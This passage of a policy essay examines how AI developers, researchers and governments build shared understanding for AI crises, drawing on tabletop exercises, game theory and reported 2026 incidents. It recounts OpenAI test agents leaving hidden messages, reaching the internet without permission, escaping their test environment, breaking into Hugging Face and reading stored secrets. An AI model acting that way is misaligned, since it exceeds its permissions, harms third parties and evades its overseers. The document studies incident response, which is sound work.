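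Numbers can cause the same confusion. A comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the post announcing the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, records a correction to the widely repeated claim that the average expert gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 23% chance. The experts had predicted that 23% of the panel would say the rapid scenario best matched what happened. An expert could be certain that the scenario won't happen and still expect 23% of the panel to choose it.

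Differences over facts and forecasts are harder to narrow, but an exercise could help with some of them. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings and reasons, read each other's, and then revise their own. This is meant to remove disagreement caused by misread definitions or hasty reasoning, so that only real disagreement remains. Developers could also contribute test results that the others haven't seen. These might help participants agree on how a particular model behaved, even if they can't settle in an afternoon whether AI will replace every occupation by 2098.

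Who takes part in an exercise could affect its results more than the discussion does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a Harvard event began, its audience put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at around 50%. AI researchers had given a median of 5% to a similar question in 2023. If an exercise attracts only worried people, they could finish with very similar mental models without having learned anything.

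Even if two people agreed on a 10% risk and a date of 2042, their values could lead them to disagree about whether faster medical research is worth the risk, or whether it would be worse for another country to develop advanced AI first. An exercise is unlikely to change either person's mind, but it can show each what the other would protect first. This helps them predict each other's decisions, including ones they dislike. For example, a developer who knows that a regulator will put public warnings ahead of a company's secrets can prepare for that decision.

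### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is the most ambitious attempt at a common account of AI risk. Governments commissioned it after a 2023 summit in Britain, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, the 2025 edition sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. It also distinguishes cases where a system undermines control from cases where people stop exercising it, which clears up much of the confusion described above.

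The report is probably most useful as a dictionary and a summary of evidence. It acknowledges that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is, and it doesn't recommend policies. This makes it easier for governments with different aims to accept, but it leaves differences over values unresolved. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) aims more narrowly for agreement on what to study.

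More than a year after the 2025 edition came out, Wilkinson and colleagues still found that "allies and rivals disagree over basic facts." Governments might have disagreed even more without the report, so this doesn't prove that it failed. But a government can endorse a long document that few of its crisis staff have read, much as a surgical team can complete a checklist without talking. The report also covers mainly what team researchers would call the taskwork model, so a duty officer who knew all of it still wouldn't know whom to phone at a frontier developer in the middle of the night.

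### Measuring the groups as if they were a team

None of these surveys measures mental models the way team researchers do. AI Impacts and Saeri and colleagues asked how likely or worrying certain outcomes are, which shows what people believe but not how they connect those beliefs. Field came closer by mapping which beliefs go together, but the map describes the whole sample, so it can't show whether a given developer and official organise their knowledge in the same way.

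Field's survey allows a crude comparison between groups. Across its nine statements, the average answers of academics and industry staff correlate at 0.91. Safety researchers' average answers correlate at only 0.42 with those of academics and 0.30 with those of industry staff. This suggests that safety researchers are the outliers, but the comparison includes only about seven of them and no separate group of officials, and averages hide how much individuals differ.

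A study could use the method that Lim and Klein used with soldiers. Developers, safety researchers and officials would rate how related each pair of about 14 concepts is, such as "shutdown", "test result", "model weights" and "public warning". A developer might link "shutdown" with customers losing a service, while a safety researcher might think of a model that resists it and an official might think of the legal power to order it. Researchers could then compute how similar the ratings are within and between the groups, before and after a joint exercise.

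Accuracy would be harder to score, because it requires an expert standard and the experts themselves disagree. It would be easier to score for the teamwork model, because researchers could ask each participant who can order a shutdown, who must be told about an incident and how soon, then check the answers against the law and the companies' written plans.

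## Joint AI crisis exercises and the real incidents of 2026

A joint exercise can at least teach participants whom to contact in a crisis. In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the federal government's first exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. It was a tabletop exercise, in which participants play roles and talk through a described crisis. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, CISA official Clayton Romans said the exercise had helped the agency work out whom to contact at the companies, and helped the companies work out whom to contact in government.

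Other governments and research institutes have since held their own AI exercises. In 2026, developers and officials also had to respond to real incidents, which differed from the rehearsals in important ways.

### Two exercises with AI companies

The four-hour June exercise took place in a Microsoft building in Virginia. CISA reports that more than 50 AI experts took part, from agencies such as the FBI and the National Security Agency and from companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia. CyberScoop counted 15 companies, but CISA names only 13. Anthropic and Google are not among the 13, though either could be one of the two unnamed companies. Several of the 13 sell cybersecurity, and none is an independent AI safety research group.

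CISA released few details of the scenario at the time, except that it simulated a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system. One participating company described it as the compromise of a critical AI system, so the AI was apparently the target rather than the attacker.

A second exercise later that year tested a draft playbook for such incidents. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes the participants as AI companies and critical infrastructure organisations that were building AI into their operations. According to CISA, about 150 specialists took part across both exercises. CISA then published the finished AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, which covers how companies can share incident information and what the agency may do with it.

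Sharing under the playbook is voluntary. The playbook should help a company that has recognised an incident and wants to report it, but it does little about a company that has misread the signs or would rather stay quiet.

Testing a draft is sensible because people often find the gaps in a plan by trying to use it. But there is little evidence that the exercises gave participants more similar mental models. Romans's comment is an organiser's impression, and CISA's stated objectives were to explore information sharing and find weaknesses in response plans, not to measure what participants understood. A contact list also goes out of date as people change jobs.

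### RAND's "Day After" exercises

RAND, a US research organisation, has run the largest series of these exercises. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain the format in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. Ten to sixteen people meet for two hours, without preparation, and play the senior officials who advise the US president in a national security crisis. An expert briefs them, and a facilitator playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion. Halfway through, the situation changes, usually for the worse.

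In this scenario, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later in the story, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems worldwide.

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. The United States could hardly do both at once. Some measures, such as isolating possibly compromised data centres, made sense in either case.

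Smith and colleagues conclude that the government needs to be able to identify an attacker quickly. This is probably true, but the scenario made the finding very likely, because its designers withheld the attacker's identity and then asked the players to consider it. The capabilities players lacked when they tried to act are more informative. All four groups wanted to shut down affected systems but questioned whether the government could. Players pointed out that officials would need help from the companies that make and run those systems, and that most AI talent works in the private sector.

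Those companies do not appear among the participants. Of the 50 people in the four sessions, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND, universities and other research organisations. They could decide to ask an AI developer for help, but nobody from a developer was there to tell them what it would agree to.

RAND ran this scenario four times with different people each time, which suited its aim of collecting ideas from a wide range of people about what the government should prepare. This design can't show whether anyone would respond better the second time. Notetakers recorded the discussions, and at the end the facilitator asked the players to review their first decisions, much as in a short debrief. Unlike researchers in some of the briefing experiments, Smith and colleagues did not measure the players' understanding before and after the exercise.

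A later scenario involved many more people. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts, about 12 per session. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus that AI helped to design. It causes a pandemic while several states and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. Participants' top priority was better systems for detecting outbreaks early.

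Their recommendations depended on a few underlying judgements, such as whether AI only adds to existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally, and whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. The exercises were useful for exposing these differences between mental models. But an official who learns that colleagues disagree about AI models still cannot reliably predict what each of them will do in a pandemic. RAND has used the same approach for other futures, including one that Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*.

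### Exercises in Europe and Canada

On 1 July 2026, ten days before the breach of Hugging Face began, RAND published the results of three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. The exercises drew on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, so at least some senior officials had to apply it to a simulated crisis.

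*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which 15 to 20 officials per session played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the players' own government had funded and promoted, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second half, a competitor released an equally capable model for anyone to download, with few safeguards, and the government lost the leverage it had had over a single developer.

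The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they debated what they were facing during time they could have spent responding. They also had no independent way to judge how dangerous the model was, so they had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. Afterwards, the officials wanted agreed thresholds, their own technical experts and regular information from developers.

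The designers built some of these problems into the story, as RAND's American team did with attribution. A government that has funded a developer will obviously find it awkward to act against that developer. The time lost over the threshold is probably better evidence, because it came from the officials' own discussion. It also resembles what happens in an emergency service without common terms.

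Two other exercises included a wider range of participants. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a session in Washington on 8 April 2025, held alongside a symposium for people from government, industry, universities and think tanks. Participants played US agencies and foreign governments that had unclear intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier developer. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "nothing in place—no plan, no manual" for such events, and doubted that anyone could write a plan to cover them all.

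CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* reports on a full-day exercise that the Canadian think tank hosted in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister. Participants came from government, academia and business. A full day gives people from different organisations more time than RAND's two hours to find out how their expectations differ, but it is harder to get senior people to attend.

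### How OpenAI and Hugging Face found the connection

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives dates for what its staff noticed and did. The table compares this timeline with what Hugging Face knew.

| Date | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
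|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission | Knows nothing of this |
| 27 June | Responders trace an alert to a test of cyber skills, and on-call staff advise that it need not stop | Knows nothing of this |
| 5–7 July | Responders find that agents have taken over an internal service, shut it down and fix it; cyber tests then resume | Knows nothing of this |
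| 11–13 July | Does not know that its agents are inside Hugging Face | An intruder breaks into its systems |
| 16 July | Learns of the breach from the news or soon after | Announces the breach without knowing who is responsible |
| 17 July | Asks, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data | Receives the enquiry |
| 19 July | Responds to a new alert and starts to stop the test | Continues its investigation |
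| 20 July | Contacts Hugging Face about login credentials that agents had collected | Replies that it has already replaced two of them because of the attack |
| 21 July | Says publicly that its models were responsible | Is already working with OpenAI |

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs much the same sequence from an OpenAI talk at a security conference, but lists the customer enquiry under 16 July. The ten days in the title of Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* appear to run from 11 July to the public statement. OpenAI says it told Hugging Face on 20 July, nine days after the breach began.

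By 17 July, the two companies may well have known enough between them to work out what had happened. OpenAI's responders knew that agents had taken over one of its own services less than two weeks earlier, and Hugging Face knew that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. As in the hidden-profile experiments, each company's information meant little without the other's.

OpenAI's question didn't reveal the connection, because Hugging Face could tell a customer whether its data was safe without discussing who the attacker was. The air traffic controller in Miami had a similar problem when he asked the crew of Flight 401 how things were coming along. The connection emerged three days later, when OpenAI asked about specific credentials. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. If they had it by 17 July, exchanging unexplained findings might have revealed the connection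 that day.

Those three days made no difference to the break-in at Hugging Face, because it was already over. But the agents were still active inside OpenAI, where on 19 July they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). If OpenAI had made the connection on 17 July, it might have stopped the agents before they read the secrets.

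### Who could stop the test

Information also failed to reach the people who needed it within OpenAI. One team had seen the agents' messages in late May, and responders found them again on 27 June. Yet in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. They approved or at least oversaw a response that fixed the damaged service. The cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the public internet the next day.

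The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* emphasises the June alert that did not stop the test. It is unclear whether the on-call staff lacked authority or judged the danger small. OpenAI now plans to specify which teams must join a response and who may decide to pause a test, isolate a system, notify outsiders or restart work. This suggests those roles were not clear enough before. Under the Incident Command System, by contrast, everyone knows that the safety officer can stop an unsafe act.

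OpenAI also plans to define which kinds of agent behaviour staff must escalate and how to respond to each level of severity. The company explains that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incident. The new definitions may matter more than the authority to stop a test, because someone with that authority will not use it if the alert looks like an ordinary technical problem.

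RAND researchers Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) had described this problem a year earlier in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. They warned that nobody had set clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommended that developers write escalation protocols and practise them regularly, and that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it.

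The June decision may look worse in hindsight than it was. To judge it fairly, we would need to know how many similar alerts OpenAI's staff had received and how many had led to nothing. OpenAI is also the main source for what its own people knew. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two independent research firms published their own findings on the same day, but OpenAI describes their task as assessing the models' behaviour. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents.

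### A crime, a fault or a safety incident

The two companies also began with different ideas of what kind of event it was. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company had informed law enforcement and was working with outside forensic specialists, as one would expect of a company that believed a criminal had attacked it. OpenAI was dealing with a test that had gone wrong. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent, but The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether his company would withdraw its complaint.

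This could matter a great deal in another case. A company will share what it knows if it expects help from its counterpart, but it may let its lawyers decide what to say if it expects to be prosecuted. The two companies seem to have avoided this problem. OpenAI (2026) thanked Hugging Face for its close collaboration, and Hugging Face's chief executive thanked OpenAI. Both statements appear in OpenAI's announcement, so they are not strong evidence of how well the work went.

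People outside the two companies had to wait longer for details. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that on 24 July OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date. It appeared 33 days later. Until then, other developers had to work out on their own whether their tests had the same weaknesses. Axios reports that in the weeks after the breach, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also broken into real systems during testing.

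On 28 July, OpenAI said that during the breach its agents had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services, along with a few accounts during other tests. It said it would keep notifying the owners of these services directly. Officials may have had no right to be told about any of this. The Next Web notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the breach.

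### Australia's Medicare portal

A government can wait even longer than a company to hear about an incident. On 10 September 2026, OpenAI notified Australia that a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, had been accessed in June. The notice came 72 to 101 days later, depending on the date of access.

These dates alone don't show what went wrong. If OpenAI's staff knew about the access in June, they failed to pass that information on. If they discovered it during the review after the Hugging Face breach, the main failure was in detection, and the notice may have come soon afterward. Clearer notification rules would fix only the first problem.

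Either way, for at least ten weeks Australian officials could not check whether the incident had caused damage or warn anyone if it had. A developer that finds such an incident also has to choose whether to call the office that runs the portal, the national cybersecurity agency or a minister. That choice is much easier to make in advance. The June 2024 exercise dealt with it for US agencies, and several foreign cybersecurity agencies took part, but a contact list only helps if someone decides to report the incident.

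### A model that went offline

In June 2026, the US government acted against an Anthropic model, which went offline as a result. This reversed the usual roles, since officials acted first and the developer had to respond.

This shows that the government could bring about a shutdown, at least in this case, but the two sides may still have understood the action differently, because a company can comply with a decision it disputes or misunderstands. To know whether roles were clear, one would have to ask officials and Anthropic's staff separately who had the authority to take the model offline, why it was taken offline, and who could allow it to return. If their answers matched, the two sides had similar teamwork models even if they disagreed about the decision.

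The European officials had discussed the downsides of acting against a developer, and RAND's American players had wanted the power to shut down dangerous systems. But in those exercises nobody from a developer had to receive such a decision, explain it to customers or argue for a different one, so officials could finish with a clear plan that the developer would not have understood or would have resisted.

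### Rehearsed crises and real ones

The exercises and the Hugging Face breach began very differently.

| | RAND's rogue-agent exercise | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| First sign | A briefing about a deadly attack | Unusual activity in a test |
| First people to decide | Players in the role of presidential advisers | On-call staff at a company |
| How people learned who did it | The organisers told them | Two companies compared what they had found |
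| Time until they knew | One week in the story | Nine days from the start of the breach |
| Developer's part | Not among the players | Held most of the evidence |

The exercises leave out the hardest part of the real incident, which was recognising that there was a crisis. Participants in a tabletop exercise already know there is one. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had to recognise from one alert that a test had become dangerous, and other people held most of the knowledge that could have helped them.

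This also limits what a common command structure could have done. Fire agencies form a unified command when they can see they are at the same fire. OpenAI and Hugging Face did not know until 20 July that they were investigating the same incident, and by then the breach had been over for a week.

Some important problems from the exercises did occur in the real incidents, though. The officials in Shamir and colleagues' study lost time because they had no threshold, and OpenAI's staff let a test continue without one. Officials in the European exercises depended on the developer's account of its model, as did almost everyone outside OpenAI for the five weeks after 21 July. The players in Smith and colleagues' study correctly predicted that the government would need information from the owners of the affected networks.

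In July, by contrast, OpenAI reached Hugging Face within about a day of its announcement, so finding the right contact does not seem to have been the main obstacle. OpenAI staff had taken part in CISA's exercise two years earlier, but Hugging Face is not on the list of companies that CISA named, so the exercise probably did little to speed up that contact. The two companies needed to know what to ask each other, which they could not have learned from a contact list.

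A more useful exercise would begin before anyone has announced a crisis. The organisers could give a developer's on-call staff an odd alert, give another company signs of a break-in, and give a government agency a report that mentions neither company. They would then record how long it took someone to connect the three, and which question led to the connection. They should also give one team at the developer a fact that its own leaders don't have.

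Participants should also have to decide when to restart the test. Exercises tend to end once participants choose a response, but OpenAI's agents reached the internet again within a day of the tests resuming. A restart also requires knowledge from several groups, since the security team may have repaired a server without knowing what safety researchers have noticed about the agents.

To find out whether any of this works, the organisers would have to bring the same people back a few months later for a different incident and compare them with similar people who had not taken part. They could ask each person separately beforehand which signs would make them stop a test and whom they would tell. If the exercise made these answers more alike but participants were no faster at recognising the second incident, it would have taught them little beyond the organisers' scenario.

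## Whether the findings hold for rival AI developers

Even a realistic exercise may not help much if the participants want different things. Almost all the research on shared mental models comes from studies of crews, platoons and surgical teams whose members succeed or fail together. Frontier developers compete for customers, staff and investment, and their governments compete with each other.

### What the team studies took for granted

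Most of the studies met five conditions that developers and governments meet only in part.

| Condition | In most team studies | Among developers and governments |
|---|---|---|
| A common goal | A researcher or commander sets it | Everyone wants to avoid a catastrophe, but each also wants to stay ahead |
| Honest sharing | Nobody gains by hiding a fact | Details of a failure can help a competitor, a regulator or someone with a lawsuit |
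| Stable roles | Each member has one job | Google competes with Anthropic and also invests in it, while governments fund, buy and regulate AI |
| Practice with feedback | Teams repeat the task and learn their score | Incidents differ from each other, and details often come out late |
| A known right answer | Experts supply one | Experts disagree about when a developer should stop |

The lack of a common goal matters most, because it gives people a reason to keep what they know to themselves. The experiments with several teams are closer to the situation of rival developers, but the researchers still set the overall goal.

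The other gaps are easier to narrow. Organisers can run more exercises and tell participants how they did. A ministry that funds a developer can leave decisions about shutting down the developer's models to a different office. The findings on briefings and cross-training probably carry over fairly well to questions that have a right answer, such as who can stop a test at a given company, since a developer gains little if others don't know whom to call.

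### When understanding a rival helps

Suppose developers A and B each see a warning sign in their newest models and must decide whether to pause training. The tables below give A's payoffs, with higher numbers for outcomes A prefers, and B's payoffs mirror A's. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real payoffs.

In a stag hunt, both developers prefer a joint pause to any other outcome. The game's name comes from two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

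| Stag hunt | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4 | 0 |
| A continues | 3 | 3 |

Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B pauses. Pausing is worth 4*p* to A on average, and continuing is worth 3 whatever B does. A should therefore pause only if 4*p* > 3, or when A is more than 75% confident that B will pause.

A shared mental model could lead both developers to pause, because only doubt prevents it. If a joint exercise raised A's confidence in B from 70% to 80%, the value of pausing would rise from 2.8 to 3.2, and A should pause. B has to be confident too, and each has to know that the other is, so an announcement that both hear should work better than private assurances. But a more accurate model can also lower confidence. If A learns in the exercise that B's staff are slow to stop a test, A has good reason to continue.

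Changing one number turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. A now gets 5 by continuing while B pauses, because A gains a valuable lead.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4 | 0 |
| A continues | 5 | 3 |

A now does better by continuing whether or not B pauses, and the same is true for B. They each end up with 3, although each would have got 4 if both had paused. Understanding each other perfectly doesn't change this, because even if A is certain that B will pause, A can get ahead by continuing.

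It is hard to tell from developers' public statements which game they are in. In the prisoner's dilemma, A also gains if B pauses, so A has good reason to praise pauses. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both call for slower development, their statements fit either game. Geoffrey Irving's complaint that companies exaggerate their need to coordinate is in effect a claim about the payoff for pausing alone, shown as 0. If pausing alone were worth more to a developer than racing, it could stop without waiting for anyone.

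Cooperation can survive in a prisoner's dilemma if the players face the same choice repeatedly. For example, developer A might gain 1 by breaking a joint pause with developer B, but lose 1 in every later round if B then refuses to pause again. A does better by keeping the agreement if it expects more than one further round on average. A developer that believes the next model could decide the race doesn't expect further rounds, so this belief is dangerous even if it is false.

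The game can also depend on how precisely people know the threshold for disaster. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites climate experiments in which players must jointly contribute enough to avoid a disaster. In one such experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) found that groups nearly always cooperated when they knew exactly how much they had to contribute, but cooperation collapsed when they knew only a range. Mengesha writes that uncertainty about the consequences has the same effect, but Barrett and Dannenberg found that uncertainty about the size of the loss had little effect on cooperation.

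AI development resembles the version that failed, because nobody knows at what level of capability a catastrophe becomes likely. Developers might gain more from agreeing on a specific warning sign than on how bad a catastrophe would be. But an agreed sign is weaker than a known threshold, because a developer may suspect that nothing will happen if it ignores the sign.

### Rivals who learned to cooperate

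Changing people's incentives may not change their behaviour straight away. In *Cutthroat Cooperation*, Johnson, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2006) studied student teams in a military simulation. They switched some teams between competitive rewards, based on each member's own results, and cooperative rewards, based on the team's. Teams adapted more easily to competition than to cooperation. Those that began with competitive rewards still shared too little information after the switch, and their decisions suffered.

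The students had competed only briefly, and the experimenters removed their reason to compete. Frontier developers have competed for years and would still compete for customers while cooperating on safety, so their habits will presumably be harder to change. On the other hand, one laboratory session gives a team little time to build trust, which has sometimes taken industries decades.

US nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Joseph Rees describes how it works in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Inspectors, some on loan from other utilities, visit each plant and rate it. The institute keeps the ratings from the public, but at a closed meeting chief executives hear, in front of their peers, how their plants compare.

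Peer pressure had limits. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987, the federal regulator closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Executives took the institute more seriously when they could see what the regulator might do if they didn't.

The utilities also found it easier to cooperate than AI developers would, because most of them served separate areas and couldn't take each other's customers. But the public would have blamed the whole industry for another meltdown. AI developers share that kind of danger to some extent, which is perhaps the best reason to expect them to cooperate.

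Airlines are a closer comparison because they compete for the same passengers. They still pool incident data through a programme in which MITRE, a non-profit, protects each airline's identity. Pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA instead of the regulator. The US government credits a joint safety team of airlines, manufacturers, unions and officials with cutting the risk of death on commercial flights by 83% between 1998 and 2008, though aircraft would probably have become safer anyway.

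The main reason to doubt that the airlines' success would carry over to rival AI developers is probably that developers' safety knowledge overlaps with their trade secrets. A developer that explains how its agents escaped from a test may also reveal what the agents can do and how it trained them, whereas an airline loses little by telling another how a crew misread a chart.

Even military enemies have cooperated in narrow ways. After several collisions and near misses, the US and Soviet navies agreed in 1972 on signals and rules for ships that were shadowing each other, and their officers met every year to review incidents. Their only shared goal was to avoid an accidental fight. Each captain only needed to know what the other ship's signals meant and what it would probably do next, so a small shared mental model was enough.

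### Secrecy, competition law and national rivalry

Developers can get around some of the secrecy by giving sensitive details to a neutral body, as airlines do. They can also share signs of trouble without explaining them. The server names and stolen credentials that linked OpenAI to the July breach, for example, would not have shown a competitor how to build a better model.

Competition law is a more awkward obstacle. US law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output, and a court might treat a joint delay of new models as such an agreement. Sharing warnings carries much less legal risk. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise competition concerns.

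A president's encouragement doesn't remove the antitrust risk. In 1940, the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, even though they claimed that officials knew and approved. Developers that want to agree on a pause would probably need Congress to permit it or a regulator to order it. They could at least ask the Justice Department beforehand how it would view a particular plan.

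National rivalry makes both problems worse, since no single regulator can bind both American and Chinese companies. Wilkinson and colleagues expect rapid progress only after a crisis makes inaction untenable, as happened with international nuclear safety rules after Chernobyl. They advise governments to draft treaty texts in advance and to give AI security institutes formal powers to act in a crisis. Mengesha has less faith in learning from disasters, because AI incidents could become more severe while leaving less time to respond. Both arguments support preparing early, and they differ mainly over how much rivals will agree to before a disaster.

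### Commitments made in advance

Mengesha proposes a public register of planned responses. An independent panel would write scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for these scenarios, stating which sign would trigger action, what they would then do, and what resources they have set aside. The authority running the register would compare the plans and point out gaps.

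A register like this would test much the same knowledge as the card-sorting task that surgical teams did in Auckland. For example, a developer's plan might assume that a cloud company will cut off a runaway agent, while the cloud company's plan assumes that the developer will. With the register, they could find this gap before an agent escapes.

Mengesha suggests that openness about plans may be enough to improve coordination substantially. That is plausible in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma a developer can file a plan and then ignore it. Mengesha also suggests bonds, which a company would lose if it failed to act on its own trigger. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a bond worth 2 would lower A's payoffs for continuing from 5 and 3 to 3 and 1. A should then pause if 4*p* > 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or if it is more than 50% confident that B will pause.

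The bond only works if someone outside the company can tell when the trigger has occurred, because a company that decides this for itself can keep its money by not checking carefully. Companies also have reasons to resist fixed triggers. Mengesha points out that vagueness preserves their bargaining power with regulators and competitors, and that a badly chosen trigger can cause costly false alarms.

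Some commitments depend on what competitors do. Mengesha cites an Anthropic proposal that would let the company lower its safeguards if another developer passed the same danger threshold without them. This protects a careful company from falling behind, but one careless competitor could lead every developer to loosen its safeguards. The opposite kind of condition, such as "we will pause if you do", would be more useful in a stag hunt.

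### The arrangements of 2026

In September, Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. Such evaluators could show each developer what the other is doing now, which an exercise can't do. If A could find out quickly that B had not paused, A could resume work before losing much. In the stag hunt, raising A's payoff for pausing alone from 0 to 2 would lower the confidence A needs that B will pause from 75% to 50%.

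This benefit depends on the evaluators' contracts. They can't reassure a competitor if they aren't allowed to tell anyone outside the company what they see. Evaluators would also be in a good position to notice the same odd behaviour at two companies, but only if their contracts let them compare what they see at each.

The White House accord of 29 September covers more companies. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

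By early December, the accord had deadlines but few results. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that officials from the federal task force met the companies on 3 December. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by then. President Trump announced the task force on 4 October. It must also report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), so its report is due at about the same time as the companies' January deadline.

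The accord may help with the stag hunt, because companies that use similar controls and meet regularly should find each other easier to predict. It can do little about a prisoner's dilemma. As NDTV Profit notes, it has no penalties and doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. An auditor the company picks and pays is also less independent than a nuclear inspector from a rival utility. The signatories left open the possibility of turning these steps into law, which would change this assessment considerably.

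The Frontier Model Forum is older. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry body in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In 2025 the members announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum is the nearest thing AI developers have to the nuclear institute, but it doesn't inspect its members, and no regulator backs it in the same way. Its membership is also narrow, given that incidents can spread to other companies. Hugging Face, the victim of the July breach, was not one of the six members, so a warning shared only within the group would not have reached it.

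None of these arrangements covers Chinese developers. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September to set up the channel. It could do for AI what the 1972 agreement did for warships, but the navies had a set of agreed signals. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

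A government also can't pass on a warning that it hasn't received. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo argues that both countries first need rules that make their big AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He thinks a likely trigger is an agent that gets into computer systems in either country without permission. Australia's ten-week wait for news about its Medicare portal suggests how slow the channel could be without reporting rules.

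Even the vocabulary needs attention, because the US government now officially writes "super intelligence" where it used to write "artificial intelligence". A duty officer in Beijing who receives an alert about a "super intelligence incident" could reasonably think it concerns only systems far more capable than people.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the two governments didn't put this in any written statement. Without a text, each military can decide what counts as involvement, and officers on the two sides could believe they agree while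 expecting quite different things. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the countries planned another round of AI talks for 27 November, which would have been a chance to settle such details.

Rivalry continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The two navies also kept building warships, so the channel can still be useful, but the rivalry suggests that it should stick to accidents, where both governments lose if they misread each other.

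### When AI agents are on the team

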